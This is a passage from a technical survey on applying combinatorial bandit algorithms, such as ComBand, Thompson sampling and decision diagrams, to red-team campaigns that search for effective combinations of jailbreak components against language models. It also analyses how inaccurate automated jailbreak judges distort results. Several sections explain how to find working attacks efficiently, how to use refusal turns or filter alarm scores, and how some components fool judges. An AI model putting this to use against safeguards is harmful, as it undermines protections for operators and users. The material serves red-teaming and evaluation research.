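The method works wherever the total weight can be computed quickly, even if the strategies don't form convenient paths. For a budget, we can write each slot as a polynomial with a term w·zᶜ for each component that has weight w and uses c units of the budget. Multiplying the polynomials collects all strategies that use the same amount of the budget into one coefficient. Kontogiannis and colleagues use this for the troop game, where it lets them describe an allocation with far fewer coordinates than the graph has edges. They also handle spanning trees, which are sets of edges that connect every point of a network without forming a loop. A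 classical theorem gives the total weight of all spanning trees as the determinant of a matrix. Kontogiannis and colleagues say this settles a question that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi had left open about running ComBand on spanning trees.

### Decision diagrams

Sometimes the rules are a long, irregular list of exclusions, and it isn't obvious what information each node should store. In *Practical Adversarial Combinatorial Bandit Algorithm via Compression of Decision Sets*, Sakaue, Ishihata and Minato (2017) use software to build the graph as a zero-suppressed binary decision diagram. Each node stands for one component and has two outgoing edges, one for including the component and one for leaving it out. The software merges nodes for the same component if their corresponding edges lead to the same nodes, and removes any node where including the component leads to a dead end. Every route that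 reaches the "accepted" end node is a permitted strategy.

Forward and backward totals then work much as they do in weight pushing. The time per attempt is proportional to the number of components times the number of nodes in the diagram, so the time saved depends on how much smaller the diagram is than the list. In one test, Sakaue and colleagues chose among networks that connect the four corners of a 3-by-10 grid. The diagram represented 81 billion such networks with 933,394 nodes. The grid's 47 edges are the components, so each attempt would take on the order of 44 million steps. But for routes between opposite corners of a 3-by-3 grid, the diagram had 31 nodes for only 12 routes, and listing them would have been simpler.

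Building the diagram took at most several seconds in every reported test. If the rules have no helpful structure, the diagram can grow exponentially, and then it is no better than listing every strategy. Independent slots are an easy case, and the running example would need only 60 nodes plus two end nodes.

### An algorithm that learns edge probabilities

These methods speed up ComBand or close relatives of it. *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a different algorithm for paths that needs neither a co-occurrence matrix nor separate exploration.

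The algorithm keeps a probability for each edge and each node, which is the chance that the next strategy passes through it. The probabilities of the edges into a node must have the same sum as those of the edges out of it. The set of all probabilities that satisfy this is called the flow polytope. To draw a strategy, the algorithm walks from the start and picks each edge with probability equal to the edge's probability divided by the current node's.

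Before each attempt, it chooses the flow x that minimizes

η · (estimated total loss of x so far) − Σ √xᵢ,

where the sum runs over all edges and nodes. The first part favors strategies that have done well. On its own it would put all the probability on the current leader, but the square root rises very steeply near zero, so the second part keeps some flow on every edge. This also helps with the single short strategy that CombEXP would miss. If we add one to the million strategies of the running example, uniform exploration tries it about once in a million attempts, whereas this rule gives it a few percent of the probability at the start.

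The algorithm represents the result of an attempt as a loss ℓ between −1 and 1. Each edge on the chosen path gets an estimate of (1 + ℓ) divided by the edge's probability, and each intermediate node gets (1 − ℓ) divided by the node's probability. Edges and nodes off the path get zero. Only edges have actual losses, but the node terms are needed to remove double counting.

A numerical case shows how. Go back to the three-slot graph, with the drawing probabilities worked out above, and suppose the components contribute these amounts to the probability of success:

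| A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The strategy A1, B2, C1 should succeed 40% of the time. Attempts that use A1 succeed 25% of the time on average, those with B2 35%, and those with C1 26%. These add up to 86% rather than 40% because each figure includes the contributions of the other slots. Subtracting the average for attempts that pass through each intermediate node corrects this. The average is 25% for the node after A1 and 21% for the node that every attempt passes through before slot C, which gives 86 − 25 − 21 = 40%.

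The cancellation works on any path because the algorithm's choice at a node doesn't depend on how it got there. The average result for an edge is therefore the average contribution before it, plus its own contribution, plus the average contribution after it. The nodes' averages cancel all the "before" and "after" parts. (The 1s in the two formulas keep the estimates from going negative, and add the same constant to every path with the same number of edges.)

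With independent slots, every attempt passes through every node, so the node terms are the same for all strategies. The algorithm therefore only has to compare components within each slot, dividing each result by its propensity. This simple comparison worked for purely random attempts, and it still works here because the algorithm fills the slots independently on any one attempt, and dividing by the propensity corrects for changes in the probabilities between attempts.

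As in ComBand, a single use of a rarely chosen edge can produce a huge estimate. Maiti and colleagues therefore add a small number γ to every probability before dividing, a technique called implicit exploration that they take from Neu's work on ordinary bandits. In the running example, with 10,000 attempts and a 95% guarantee, γ would be about 0.01. The estimated loss of a component used 1% of the time would then be about half what it should be. This makes rarely used components look better than they are, so the algorithm is more likely to try them again.

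When paths differ in length, the constants no longer cancel, and short paths would look better than they are. To correct this, the algorithm adds a coordinate, with its own estimated loss, for each layer of the graph that a path can skip, so that every path has the same constant.

**Shortening long paths.** So far, the regret bound grows with the square root of the longest path's length. To improve the bound for very long paths, Maiti and colleagues count the routes from the start to each node and mark the incoming edge that the most routes use. Taking an unmarked edge at least doubles the route count, so a path can contain at most log₂N unmarked edges, where N is the total number of paths. The marked edges form a tree, and they add shortcut edges that cover any stretch of marked edges in two steps. Every path in the new graph has a length of order log N, and the number of edges grows by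 at most a logarithmic factor. This helps when paths have long stretches with little choice, but not in the running example, where paths have six edges and log₂N is about 20.

### What the guarantee is worth

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's regret is of order √(|E| T log(N/δ)), where |E| is the number of edges, ignoring logarithmic factors in |E|. Maiti and colleagues also prove that for graphs with at most d edges and N paths, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(dT log N / log d), so the worst-case bound can't be improved much. An earlier efficient algorithm by Hazan and Karnin achieved the same rate on average. The new one also bounds the regret of a single run, even if the target reacts to earlier attempts. This may matter to a red team, which usually runs a campaign once.

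For independent slots, the rate is about 1,900 lost successes in 10,000 attempts, ignoring constants, which matches the optimal rate that Cohen and colleagues found. But the constants are large. For paths of equal length K, one term of the proven bound is 18√((K + 1)(|E| + 1)T). If the red team scores a success as −1 and a failure as 1, that term alone allows about 18,600 lost successes in the running example. The campaign can't lose more than 10,000, so the new guarantee, like ComBand's, is uninformative at this size.

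Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, built on the same loss estimates. Their analysis allows the observed result to be random as long as its average is the sum of the edge losses, which covers a judge who returns only success or failure. Their algorithm's expected regret grows as log T if the target stays fixed and as √T if it changes, and the algorithm can be run without advance information about which case applies. For a fixed target, the bound divides log T by the gap between each inferior component and the best one, then sums the results. The running example has 54 inferior components, each with a gap of 0.048, which gives roughly 10,400 lost successes at 10,000 attempts and 15,500 at a million, again ignoring constants. The slow growth would help only in campaigns much longer than 10,000 attempts.

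Using a graph can also make the bound worse than necessary. Suppose a strategy is any six of the 60 components, with no slots. The graph then has to track how many components have been picked, so the same component appears on up to six edges, and each edge adds to the bound. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, avoid this by keeping one weight per component, as ComBand does. An older algorithm by Zimmert and Lattimore had the right regret but adjusted its estimates with a term that depends on pairs of components, so a strategy's weight was no longer a product of component weights. Bacchiocchi and colleagues replace that term with a slightly larger one that depends on single components, so dynamic programming can draw strategies again. Their bound improves on Maiti and colleagues' by a factor of √m, or about 2.4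 for six components. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in long enough campaigns.

### Regret or running time?

Kontogiannis and colleagues call Maiti and colleagues' running time "polynomial yet impractical". The bottleneck is the minimization before each attempt. Maiti and colleagues suggest solving it with the ellipsoid method, a general procedure that is reliable in theory but slow in practice. The kernel method only evaluates totals and inverts a matrix, but its guarantee is weaker, with regret growing as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

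The criticism comes from a setting where computing time matters most. Kontogiannis and colleagues want to find approximate equilibria of games, where each round is a quick calculation, and they judge an algorithm by the number of rounds times the computation per round. Their main tables show large improvements over older algorithms on this measure but give no figure for Maiti and colleagues' algorithm, so it is unclear how much the two differ.

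Each attempt requires a call to the target and a judgment of the response, so a good deal of arithmetic is worthwhile if it saves attempts. The minimization may not be very hard either. Maiti and colleagues show that an approximate answer is enough, and other solvers could replace the ellipsoid method. If the slots are independent, the problem splits into six separate ones with ten probabilities each, and a computer can solve each by searching for a single number.

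The kernel method's guarantee applies only to campaigns of at least 8d²m attempts, which is 172,800 in the running example. The formula for its exploration rate gives 50% at that length, but an impossible 129% for a campaign of 10,000 attempts.

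## What if attack components work only in combination?

The additive model can fail completely. Suppose an attack succeeds exactly when the components in slots 1 and 2 have the same index, so that the third component of slot 1 works only with the third component of slot 2. The other four slots make no difference, so 100,000 of the million strategies always succeed and the rest never do. But when the rest of the strategy is chosen at random, each of the 60 components has a success rate of 10%, and the additive model that best fits such data predicts 10% for every strategy.

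Comparing components after 10,000 random attempts would therefore give no reason to prefer any of them. Choosing the most successful component in each slot could still produce a match by luck. The third components of slots 1 and 2 succeed in exactly the same attempts, so if one happens to lead its slot, the other is probably near the top of its own, and combining the two leaders would often give a match. ComBand could also drift towards a match, because using one component more often raises the success rate of its partner. But the guarantees for the additive model don't cover either outcome.

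(The example is hard for the model, not for the red team, which would find a working strategy after about ten random attempts and could simply go on using it.)

### Adding up log-odds

A logistic model is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of to the probability itself:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x)).

A logistic model always gives a success probability between 0 and 1, and in it a good component helps more when the other components are also good. In the running example, the worst strategy succeeds 1.2% of the time and the best 30%, and each good component adds 4.8 percentage points regardless of the others. In a logistic version with the same two extremes, each good component multiplies the odds of success by 1.81, so the first raises the success rate only from 1.2% to 2.2%, while the sixth raises it from 19%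 to 30%.

### One hurdle per component

In a conjunctive model, each component has to pass its own hurdle, and the attack succeeds only if all six do. If component i passes with probability qᵢ, independently of the others, then

p(x) = the product of qᵢ over the six components used.

If one component has a q near zero, the whole strategy almost always fails, however good the other five are. For the best and worst strategies to have the same success rates as before, good components must pass 82% of the time and ordinary ones 48%.

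This makes learning from random attempts harder, because most strategies contain several weak components. The average strategy succeeds 1.8% of the time, compared with 4% in the additive version. After 10,000 random attempts, a good component would have about 29 successes in 1,000 attempts and an ordinary one about 17. The red team would have slightly more than a one-in-three chance of identifying the good component in all six slots, which was almost certain in the additive version. The logistic version gives similar numbers, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when success is rare.

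If the parameters are known, dynamic programming still finds the best strategy in both models. The logistic function is increasing, so the strategy with the largest θ·x also has the largest probability of success. For the conjunctive model, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log qᵢ without changing how the strategies rank. In both cases, the best strategy is the path with the largest total, or longest path, which the backward pass from weight pushing can find.

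However, neither model can represent the matching example, because in both, the best component for slot 2 is the same whatever slot 1 contains (unless a rule forbids the combination).

### Why ComBand's estimate doesn't carry over

ComBand's estimate, Y C⁺x, is right on average because the mean of Y is θ·x, so θ can be factored out of the sum over strategies. In the logistic model, the mean of Y is a nonlinear function of θ·x, so θ can't be factored out. Converting each outcome to log-odds first doesn't help, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are minus and plus infinity. Taking logarithms in the conjunctive model fails for the same reason, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

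If the red team runs ComBand anyway, its estimates will on average match the additive model that best fits p(x) under the current propensities, and that model changes as the propensities change. In the conjunctive version of the running example, a good component adds about 1.2 percentage points when the other slots are filled at random, and about 12 once they all hold good components. ComBand's running totals would therefore sum estimates of different quantities. With independent slots, ComBand would probably still shift toward the good components, since they always add more than the others, but the proof of its regret bound no longer applies.

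### Thompson sampling with a longest path

Thompson sampling suits the logistic model better, because it can fit the whole history of outcomes at once. Russo and colleagues show how to do this for a driver who takes a recommended route and then gives the whole route a single yes-or-no rating. In red-team terms, the procedure is:

1. Choose a prior distribution for the 60 contributions to the log-odds.
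2. Find the contributions that are most probable given the prior and all the outcomes so far. With a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, which Newton's method finds quickly.
3. Replace the posterior by a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. This is the Laplace approximation.
4. Draw one set of 60 contributions from that distribution.
5. Find the longest path for the contributions drawn.
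6. Try that strategy, record the 0 or 1, and go back to step 2.

The random draws provide the exploration, so the algorithm doesn't need a co-occurrence matrix or a separate exploration step. Much the same procedure works for the conjunctive model because its likelihood also has a single peak when written in terms of log qᵢ, which can't be above zero.

Russo and colleagues tested the method on a network with 184,756 routes, and the regret per trip shrank towards zero. They couldn't compare it with exact Thompson sampling there, because the exact posterior is too hard to compute. On two simpler problems where they could compare the two, the approximation did about as well. Step 2 gets slower as the history grows, but they also describe a version that takes a single Newton step after each attempt.

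### Which guarantees apply to a single outcome per attempt

For the additive model, Thompson sampling has a regret bound that is informative at 10,000 attempts. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proved that its expected regret is at most √(HdT/2), where d is the number of dimensions, T is the number of attempts, and H is the entropy of the prior belief about which strategy is best. H measures how spread out that belief is. With N strategies it can't exceed ln N, which is 13.8 for a million strategies. With the 55 dimensions that the data can determine, the bound is about 1,950 lost successes, compared with 9,974 for ComBand. If the red team could narrow the search to 1,000 equally likely candidates beforehand, the bound would fall to about 1,380. The bound is an average over the problems that the prior considers possible, so it guarantees little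 if the prior is badly wrong. It also assumes a fixed target and exact draws from the posterior.

The logistic model is a generalised linear bandit, a family whose theory also assumes one outcome per attempt and allows the slot structure. The guarantees here are much weaker. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, bound the regret by a multiple of d^(3/2)√T log T, but only if the algorithm discounts its evidence by a factor of about d. With 55 dimensions, it would take 55 outcomes to count as much as one normally does, and the random draws would spread more than seven times as widely. Without the discount, their bound grows exponentially with d. Even with the discount, d^(3/2)√T is about 41,000 for a campaign of 10,000 attempts, before constants and the logarithm. They also prove a lower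 bound showing that regret can grow as d^(3/2)√T when the discount is this heavy, so the extra exploration can increase regret.

Learning is also difficult where success is very rare, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. A change in the log-odds barely changes the probability, so outcomes provide little information about the parameters. Many bounds include a constant κ, which is 1 divided by the slope of the curve at its flattest relevant point. κ is about 84 if the success rate at that point is 1.2%, and about a million if it is one in a million. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) notes that κ can grow exponentially with the size of the parameters, and that the regret bounds of some fast algorithms are proportional to κ.

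*Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (Perneczky, Abeille and Janz, 2026) proves a bound whose main term shrinks when the best strategy's outcomes vary little. It also reports that two earlier proofs of such bounds were flawed. The algorithm begins with a warm-up that tries the strategies with the most uncertain estimates until the estimates for all strategies are good. In the logistic version of the running example, the warm-up would take tens of millions of attempts, even with generous assumptions about the constants. Perneczky and colleagues say that recomputing one matrix from the full history at every step would remove the warm-up. They rule this out because they want an algorithm that never revisits old data, but a red team with 10,000 attempts could easily do the recomputation.

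*On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* (Dong, Ma and Van Roy, 2019) shows that better proofs can't give a strong guarantee for every logistic problem. For any bound that is polynomial in d and grows more slowly than T by some fixed power, there is a logistic problem on which every algorithm does worse. This is because a steep curve can give nearly identical strategies very different success rates. Suppose each of six slots has one right component, which adds 20 to the log-odds, and the starting level is −110. With all six right, the log-odds are 10 and the attack nearly always succeeds. With five, they are −10 and it succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Only one strategy in a million works, and trying its neighbors reveals almost nothing about it. The additive model rules this out, but the logistic and conjunctive models don't.

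Dong and colleagues also prove a positive result that doesn't depend on the steepness of the curve. The result requires the best strategy to succeed more than half the time whatever the true parameters are, but a red team attacking a well-defended model can't assume this.

### Guarantees that need an outcome for each component

*Combinatorial Logistic Bandits* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that choose a set of components whose yes-or-no outcomes follow a logistic model. Its best regret bound grows as d√T, without κ in the leading term. The setting is further from the red team's problem than it sounds, because the algorithm receives semi-bandit feedback, a separate 0 or 1 for each component that produces an outcome. For example, a content network has data on which of its servers reached which users.

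*Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Wen, Kveton and Ashkan, 2014) uses the same loop as above, drawing parameters and passing them to an optimizer that finds the best combination. Its guarantee also requires observing every chosen component separately. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Oh, 2025) allows rewards that can be almost any function of the components' outcomes, but its guarantee for them requires the same feedback. In the conjunctive model, that feedback would show which hurdles a failed attack had passed. If a red team sees only that the attack failed, it can still use these algorithms' optimization step, but the guarantees don't apply.

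### Paying for interactions

To handle the matching example, a model needs terms for pairs of components. A pairwise model gives each strategy the score

s(x) = Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of components from different slots. The success probability can be the score itself or a logistic function of it. The matching example now fits exactly, with θᵢⱼ = 1 for the ten matching pairs and 0 for everything else.

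Any two slots have 100 pairs of components, so interactions between adjacent slots add 500 parameters to the original 60, and interactions between all 15 pairs of slots add 1,500. If the probability equals the score, the model is still additive, with each pair of components treated as an extra component, so Russo and Van Roy's bound still applies. As before, only the dimensions that the data can determine need to be counted in the bound.

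| Model | Parameters | Determined by the data | Bound at 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 60 | 55 | 1,950 |
| Adjacent slots | 560 | 460 | 5,640 |
| All pairs of slots | 1,560 | 1,270 | 9,370 |

With all pairs included, the bound is almost as uninformative as ComBand's. There is also less evidence about each pair, because 10,000 random attempts use each component about 1,000 times but each pair only about 100 times. About 100 uses are plenty for the matching example, where a pair succeeds either always or never, but too few to detect small effects.

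Modeling pairs may not be enough either. If an attack succeeded only when the indices in slots 1, 2 and 3 added up to a multiple of ten, every pair of components would have a success rate of 10%, and the pairwise model would be as useless as the additive model is when success depends on matching pairs. Three-way terms would add another 20,000 parameters. A neural network over text embeddings can also model interactions, but it lacks the structure that dynamic programming relies on.

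### Finding the best strategy when pairs interact

Interactions also make the search for the best strategy harder. If only adjacent slots interact, the 510-edge graph described earlier is enough. If a component can interact with those up to two slots back, each node must record the last two components, and the graph needs 4,110 edges. Interactions up to three slots back require 31,110 edges, and up to four require 211,110. When all pairs can interact, the graph has 1,111,110 edges, more than the number of strategies. Reordering the slots to put interacting ones next to each other can reduce the number of edges. The matching example needs only 150 because its two interacting slots are adjacent.

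*Special cases of the quadratic shortest path problem* (2016) reports the same divide for routes through a network. The problem can be solved in polynomial time on acyclic graphs if only neighboring edges interact. If any two edges can interact, no polynomial-time method can even approximate the best route in general, unless P = NP. This limit matters for twelve slots but hardly for six, because a computer can still score every six-slot strategy directly.

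Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017) addressed a very similar problem at Amazon in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*. A web page has several slots, each slot has several possible contents, and each visitor either takes the desired action or doesn't. They used Thompson sampling with pairwise terms and a probit curve, which closely resembles the logistic one. To choose a layout, they start from a random one, pick a slot at random, switch it to the best content given what is in the other slots, and repeat. In a live test with 48 layouts, a week of this raised the purchase rate by 21% compared with the median layout. This shows the method can work with one outcome per visitor, but 48 layouts are few enough to test individually.

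A search that changes one slot at a time can get stuck on a weaker combination. Suppose an attack has two slots, and using option 3 in both succeeds half the time while using option 7 in both always succeeds. If the search starts from the first pair, changing either slot alone breaks the match and lowers the success rate, so it never reaches the second pair. Hill and colleagues reduce this risk by restarting from several random layouts and keeping the best result.

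Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Multivariate Bandit Algorithm with Path Planning*, found the regression in this method slow. In their simulations, with three slots of ten options each, it made one choice every four seconds. One of their alternatives made about 22 choices per second by keeping only counts of successes and failures. It fills one random slot using each option's own record, then fills the others using the records of the pairs their options would form with the first choice. In the matching example, it favors a match only if it fills slot 1 or slot 2 first. The counts also don't correct for the effects of options in the other slots. At four seconds per choice, the regression would add about 11 hours to a campaign of 10,000 attempts, which a red team might well accept in return for better estimates, though six slots would take longer.

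### When a linear model is only roughly right

A red team may prefer to keep the additive model and accept some error. Research on misspecified linear bandits measures that error by ε, the largest gap between a strategy's true success probability and the best linear approximation to it. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), the best known regret bounds grow as d√T + ε√d·T, ignoring logarithms. In each episode, one algorithm for this setting, from *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), tries a well-spread selection of the actions that might still be best, estimates their rewards by least squares, and drops those that are clearly worse.

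The second term of the bound is proportional to T, so the bound on the average loss per attempt doesn't shrink to zero however long the campaign runs. For the matching example, ε is 0.5, and the bound is useless. For the conjunctive version of the running example, ε is about 0.05, and ε√d·T comes to about 3,800 lost successes in 10,000 attempts. That is more than the 3,000 successes the best strategy would bring, so the bound is useless there too.

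That is far too pessimistic about the conjunctive case. An additive model fitted to random attempts would predict a success rate of about 8% for the best strategy, when the true rate is 30%. Given enough data, though, it would still rank the good component first in every slot, so the red team would choose the right strategy. A few dozen attempts with that strategy would then show that the prediction was too low.

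*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) proposes a measure of error that takes this into account. It allows a larger error for a strategy the further that strategy falls short of the best one, and the paper shows that a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm then achieves regret of order √T without any changes. In the conjunctive version, an additive approximation can be exact for the best strategy and wrong elsewhere by at most 44% of the shortfall. In the matching example, no additive approximation gets the figure below 100%. Any problem can meet 100%, because a model that gives every strategy the best strategy's success rate is off by exactly the shortfall, but such a model can't tell strategies apart.

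## How much is lost when the outcome is one bit and the judge makes mistakes?

The guarantees so far all cover the number of successes that the judge records, but a red team wants real successes. Its records don't include a separate outcome for each component or how close a failed attempt came, and some of the recorded outcomes are wrong.

### One outcome where there could be six

The best regret that an algorithm can guarantee depends on the feedback it gets after each attempt. Wen (2025), in *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback*, lists the rates for the three kinds of feedback. The table gives these rates divided by m, so that an attempt can lose at most one success, and omits constants and logarithms.

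| What the red team sees | Best achievable regret | Running example, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every component, used or not | √T | 100 |
| A score for each component used (semi-bandit) | √(dT/m) | 316 |
| One number for the strategy (full-bandit) | √(mdT) | 1,897 |

Seeing one number instead of six multiplies the regret by six. Because total regret grows as √T, reaching the same regret per attempt then takes 36 times as many attempts. By these rates, getting the worst-case regret down to 0.05 per attempt takes about 4,000 attempts with semi-bandit feedback and 144,000 without it.

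The lower bound from Audibert and colleagues includes a factor of only √6, as having a sixth as many observations might suggest, because each component's score in their example has its own random noise. Cohen and colleagues found the other √6 by giving all the components the same noise, which doesn't average out when the scores are added. A judge's 0 or 1 is just as noisy when a strategy succeeds about half the time, so reducing the total to a single bit doesn't worsen the worst-case rate.

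Maiti and colleagues prove a lower bound on lost successes that sums √(dᵢT) over the slots, where dᵢ is the number of components in slot i and T is the number of attempts. At 10,000 attempts, a slot with ten components adds about 316 lost successes to the bound, and a slot with forty adds 632. Thirty extra components add about 316 if they all go into an existing slot of ten, but about 950 if they form three new slots of ten.

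### Signals in between

Sometimes a red team can record more than the final verdict. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well commercial models resist known attacks. Some of its attack components are follow-up messages, sent only after the target has answered. In such attacks, the red team can log the turn at which the target refused.

Bandit researchers call this cascading feedback. *Combinatorial Bandits for Maximum Value Reward Function under Max Value-Index Feedback* (Wang, Chen and Vojnović, 2023) describes it as revealing the outcomes of an ordered list one by one until some stopping condition is met. It suits the conjunctive model if each slot is one turn of a conversation and a failed hurdle is a refusal that ends the conversation. A refusal at the third turn then shows that the first two components passed and the third failed, but it gives no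 information about the rest.

In the conjunctive version of the running example, a random attempt would reveal the results of about two hurdles on average. All 10,000 attempts would test the first slot, where the good component passes 82% of the time and the others 48%, so the red team would quickly find the good one. Only about 350 attempts would reach the last slot, or 35 per component. The difference between a good component and an ordinary one there would still be about three times its standard deviation, compared with less than twice if the red team saw only final verdicts. This advantage depends on the turns matching the slots.

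Wang and colleagues study a setting with less feedback. Their algorithm picks several arms, each arm produces its own random score, and the algorithm sees only the highest score and which arm produced it. This also reveals something about the other chosen arms. For example, if each arm gives either zero or a fixed value of its own, a winning value of 0.6 means that every chosen arm with a higher value gave zero. Their regret bound is comparable to those for semi-bandit feedback. A red team would get a similar signal from a safety filter that reported its highest alarm score and the component that set it off. However, the red team wants to keep that score low, and the bound is for algorithms that maximize it, so the bound doesn't carry over.

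### What rare success costs

With rare successes, most attempts return a 0 and provide little information. Suppose a red team wants to know whether a strategy succeeds 1% or 2% of the time, and wants to be right 95% of the time in either case. Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, use an inequality that gives the minimum number of attempts. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

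kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how well one yes-or-no outcome with probability p distinguishes p from q. If the true rate is 1%, the expected number of attempts n must satisfy

n · kl(0.01, 0.02) ≥ kl(0.05, 0.95).

The numbers on the right are the chances that the red team concludes "2%" when the true rate is 1% and when it is 2%. The right side is 2.65 and kl(0.01, 0.02) is 0.00312, so n is at least 850. (A common shortcut replaces 2.65 with ln(1/0.05), or 3.00, which gives 960.) A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough can come close to the minimum of 850, while one that fixes the number of attempts in advance needs roughly 1,600.

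| Rates to tell apart | Minimum attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 72 |
| 1% and 2% | 850 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 8,600 |
| 50% and 51% | 13,200 |

Each time both rates fall by a factor of ten, the minimum rises about tenfold. The last row shows that a gap of one percentage point is much easier to detect when the rates are near zero than when they are near one half, so low success rates aren't the whole problem. But when the best strategy succeeds 2% of the time, no gap can be larger than two points.

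### Graded scores

A judge that returns a score between 0 and 1 can distinguish a flat refusal from a partly useful answer. Suppose the two strategies with success rates of 1% and 2% have average scores of 0.10 and 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores are roughly normal, the same kind of calculation gives a minimum of about 85 attempts instead of 850. ComBand can use these scores directly if their average is additive.

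However, the algorithm then maximizes the average score instead of the success rate. It ranks a strategy that always scores 0.4 above one that scores 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, even if a score of 0.4 never counts as a success.

Graded scores may also add little. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges, two of which return graded scores. StrongReject gives every refusal a zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are, so its scores are hardly more informative than a yes or no when the target nearly always refuses. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each, and counts a total of 0.25 as at least a partial success.

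*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and found no consistent relationship, even after averaging the scores of several judges. This probably overstates the problem, because every response in the comparison had already passed one judge, which removed most of the clear refusals, the easiest cases to score. Still, a red team would be wise to use graded scores only for choosing what to try next, and to count successes separately.

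### When the judge is wrong

Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge marks as successes, and β the false-negative rate, the share of real successes that it misses. If a strategy really succeeds with probability p, the judge records a success with probability

α(1 − p) + (1 − β)p = α + (1 − α − β)p.

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed (p = 1%), and the judge records 5% of failures as successes (α = 5%) and misses 20% of real successes (β = 20%). In 10,000 attempts there are 100 real successes, of which the judge records 80. It also records 495 of the 9,900 failures as successes. Only 80 of the 575 recorded successes are real, or about 14%.

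If the error rates are the same for every strategy and α + β is below 1, the ranking of strategies stays the same. All gaps are multiplied by 1 − α − β, here 0.75. The additive model also still holds, because every strategy uses six components and the constant α can be divided equally among them. But the red team needs more attempts to learn which components are better. In 1,000 random attempts with each component, a good component of the running example would have 113 recorded successes and an ordinary one 77, where a perfect judge would record 84 and 36. The red team would need about 2.7 times as many attempts to be equally sure which is better.

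The damage is greater when success is rare, and most of it comes from false positives.

| Judge | Recorded rates for true rates of 1% and 2% | Minimum attempts to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% and 2% | 850 |
| Misses 20% of successes | 0.8% and 1.6% | 1,070 |
| Marks 5% of failures as successes | 5.95% and 6.9% | 3,600 |
| Makes both errors | 5.75% and 6.5% | 5,500 |

The red team could solve the formula for p, but the estimate is sensitive to small errors in α. With a recorded rate of 5.75%, the formula gives the correct answer of 1% if the red team uses the true α of 5%. It gives 2.3% if the team uses 4%, and a negative number if it uses 6%. Validation studies rarely measure α that precisely. For example, Timm and colleagues checked 354 failed attempts and got a 95% confidence interval for α from 1.1% to 4.4%.

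### Errors that depend on the strategy

A bandit algorithm looks for whatever gets recorded as success. If some strategies fool the judge more than others, it will find them.

Suppose one slot of the running example includes a component that does little for real success but garbles the response, raising the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. The best strategy really succeeds 30% of the time and has a recorded rate of 27.5%. Replacing its good component in that slot with the garbling one lowers the real rate to 25.2% but raises the recorded rate to 31.4%, so the algorithm would make the swap. If every slot had such a component, dynamic programming would select all six, producing a strategy with a recorded rate of 65% and a real rate of 1.2%.

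*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a real case of this with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small random changes to a request. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 tries per request and counts the request as broken if the judge flags any response. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest share of broken requests, but the lowest after each attack's share was multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Repeated tries make at least one false positive almost certain. With α = 5%, a strategy that never works has a 95% chance of at least one recorded success in 60 attempts. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

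### How accurate are the judges?

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) gave an early figure for judge accuracy in *h4rm3l*, a system that searches for combined attacks. Its judge, built on GPT-4, was right on 78% of a sample of 122 responses, compared with 93% for human annotators. Of the responses the judge marked as harmful, 72% were harmful, and it caught 76% of all the harmful ones. The human figure is probably a little high, because the correct answer was the consensus of the same annotators.

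Newer judges do better. Mu ran all six on two sets of human-labeled responses, JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva, and JADES came first on both. Timm and colleagues used three automated evaluators, all of which had to agree before a response counted as a success, and checked them on 600 responses. The last column below applies the formula to a strategy that really succeeds 1% of the time. (For Mu's tests, the false-negative rates follow from the other published figures.)

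| Judge and test set | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, JailbreakQR | 92.3% | 5.8% | 9% | 14% |
| JADES, JailMeter-Eva | 95.2% | 3.9% | 8% | 19% |
| JailbreakBench's judge, JailMeter-Eva | 85.5% | 12% | 25% | 6% |
| Timm and colleagues' evaluators | 89.0% | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25% |

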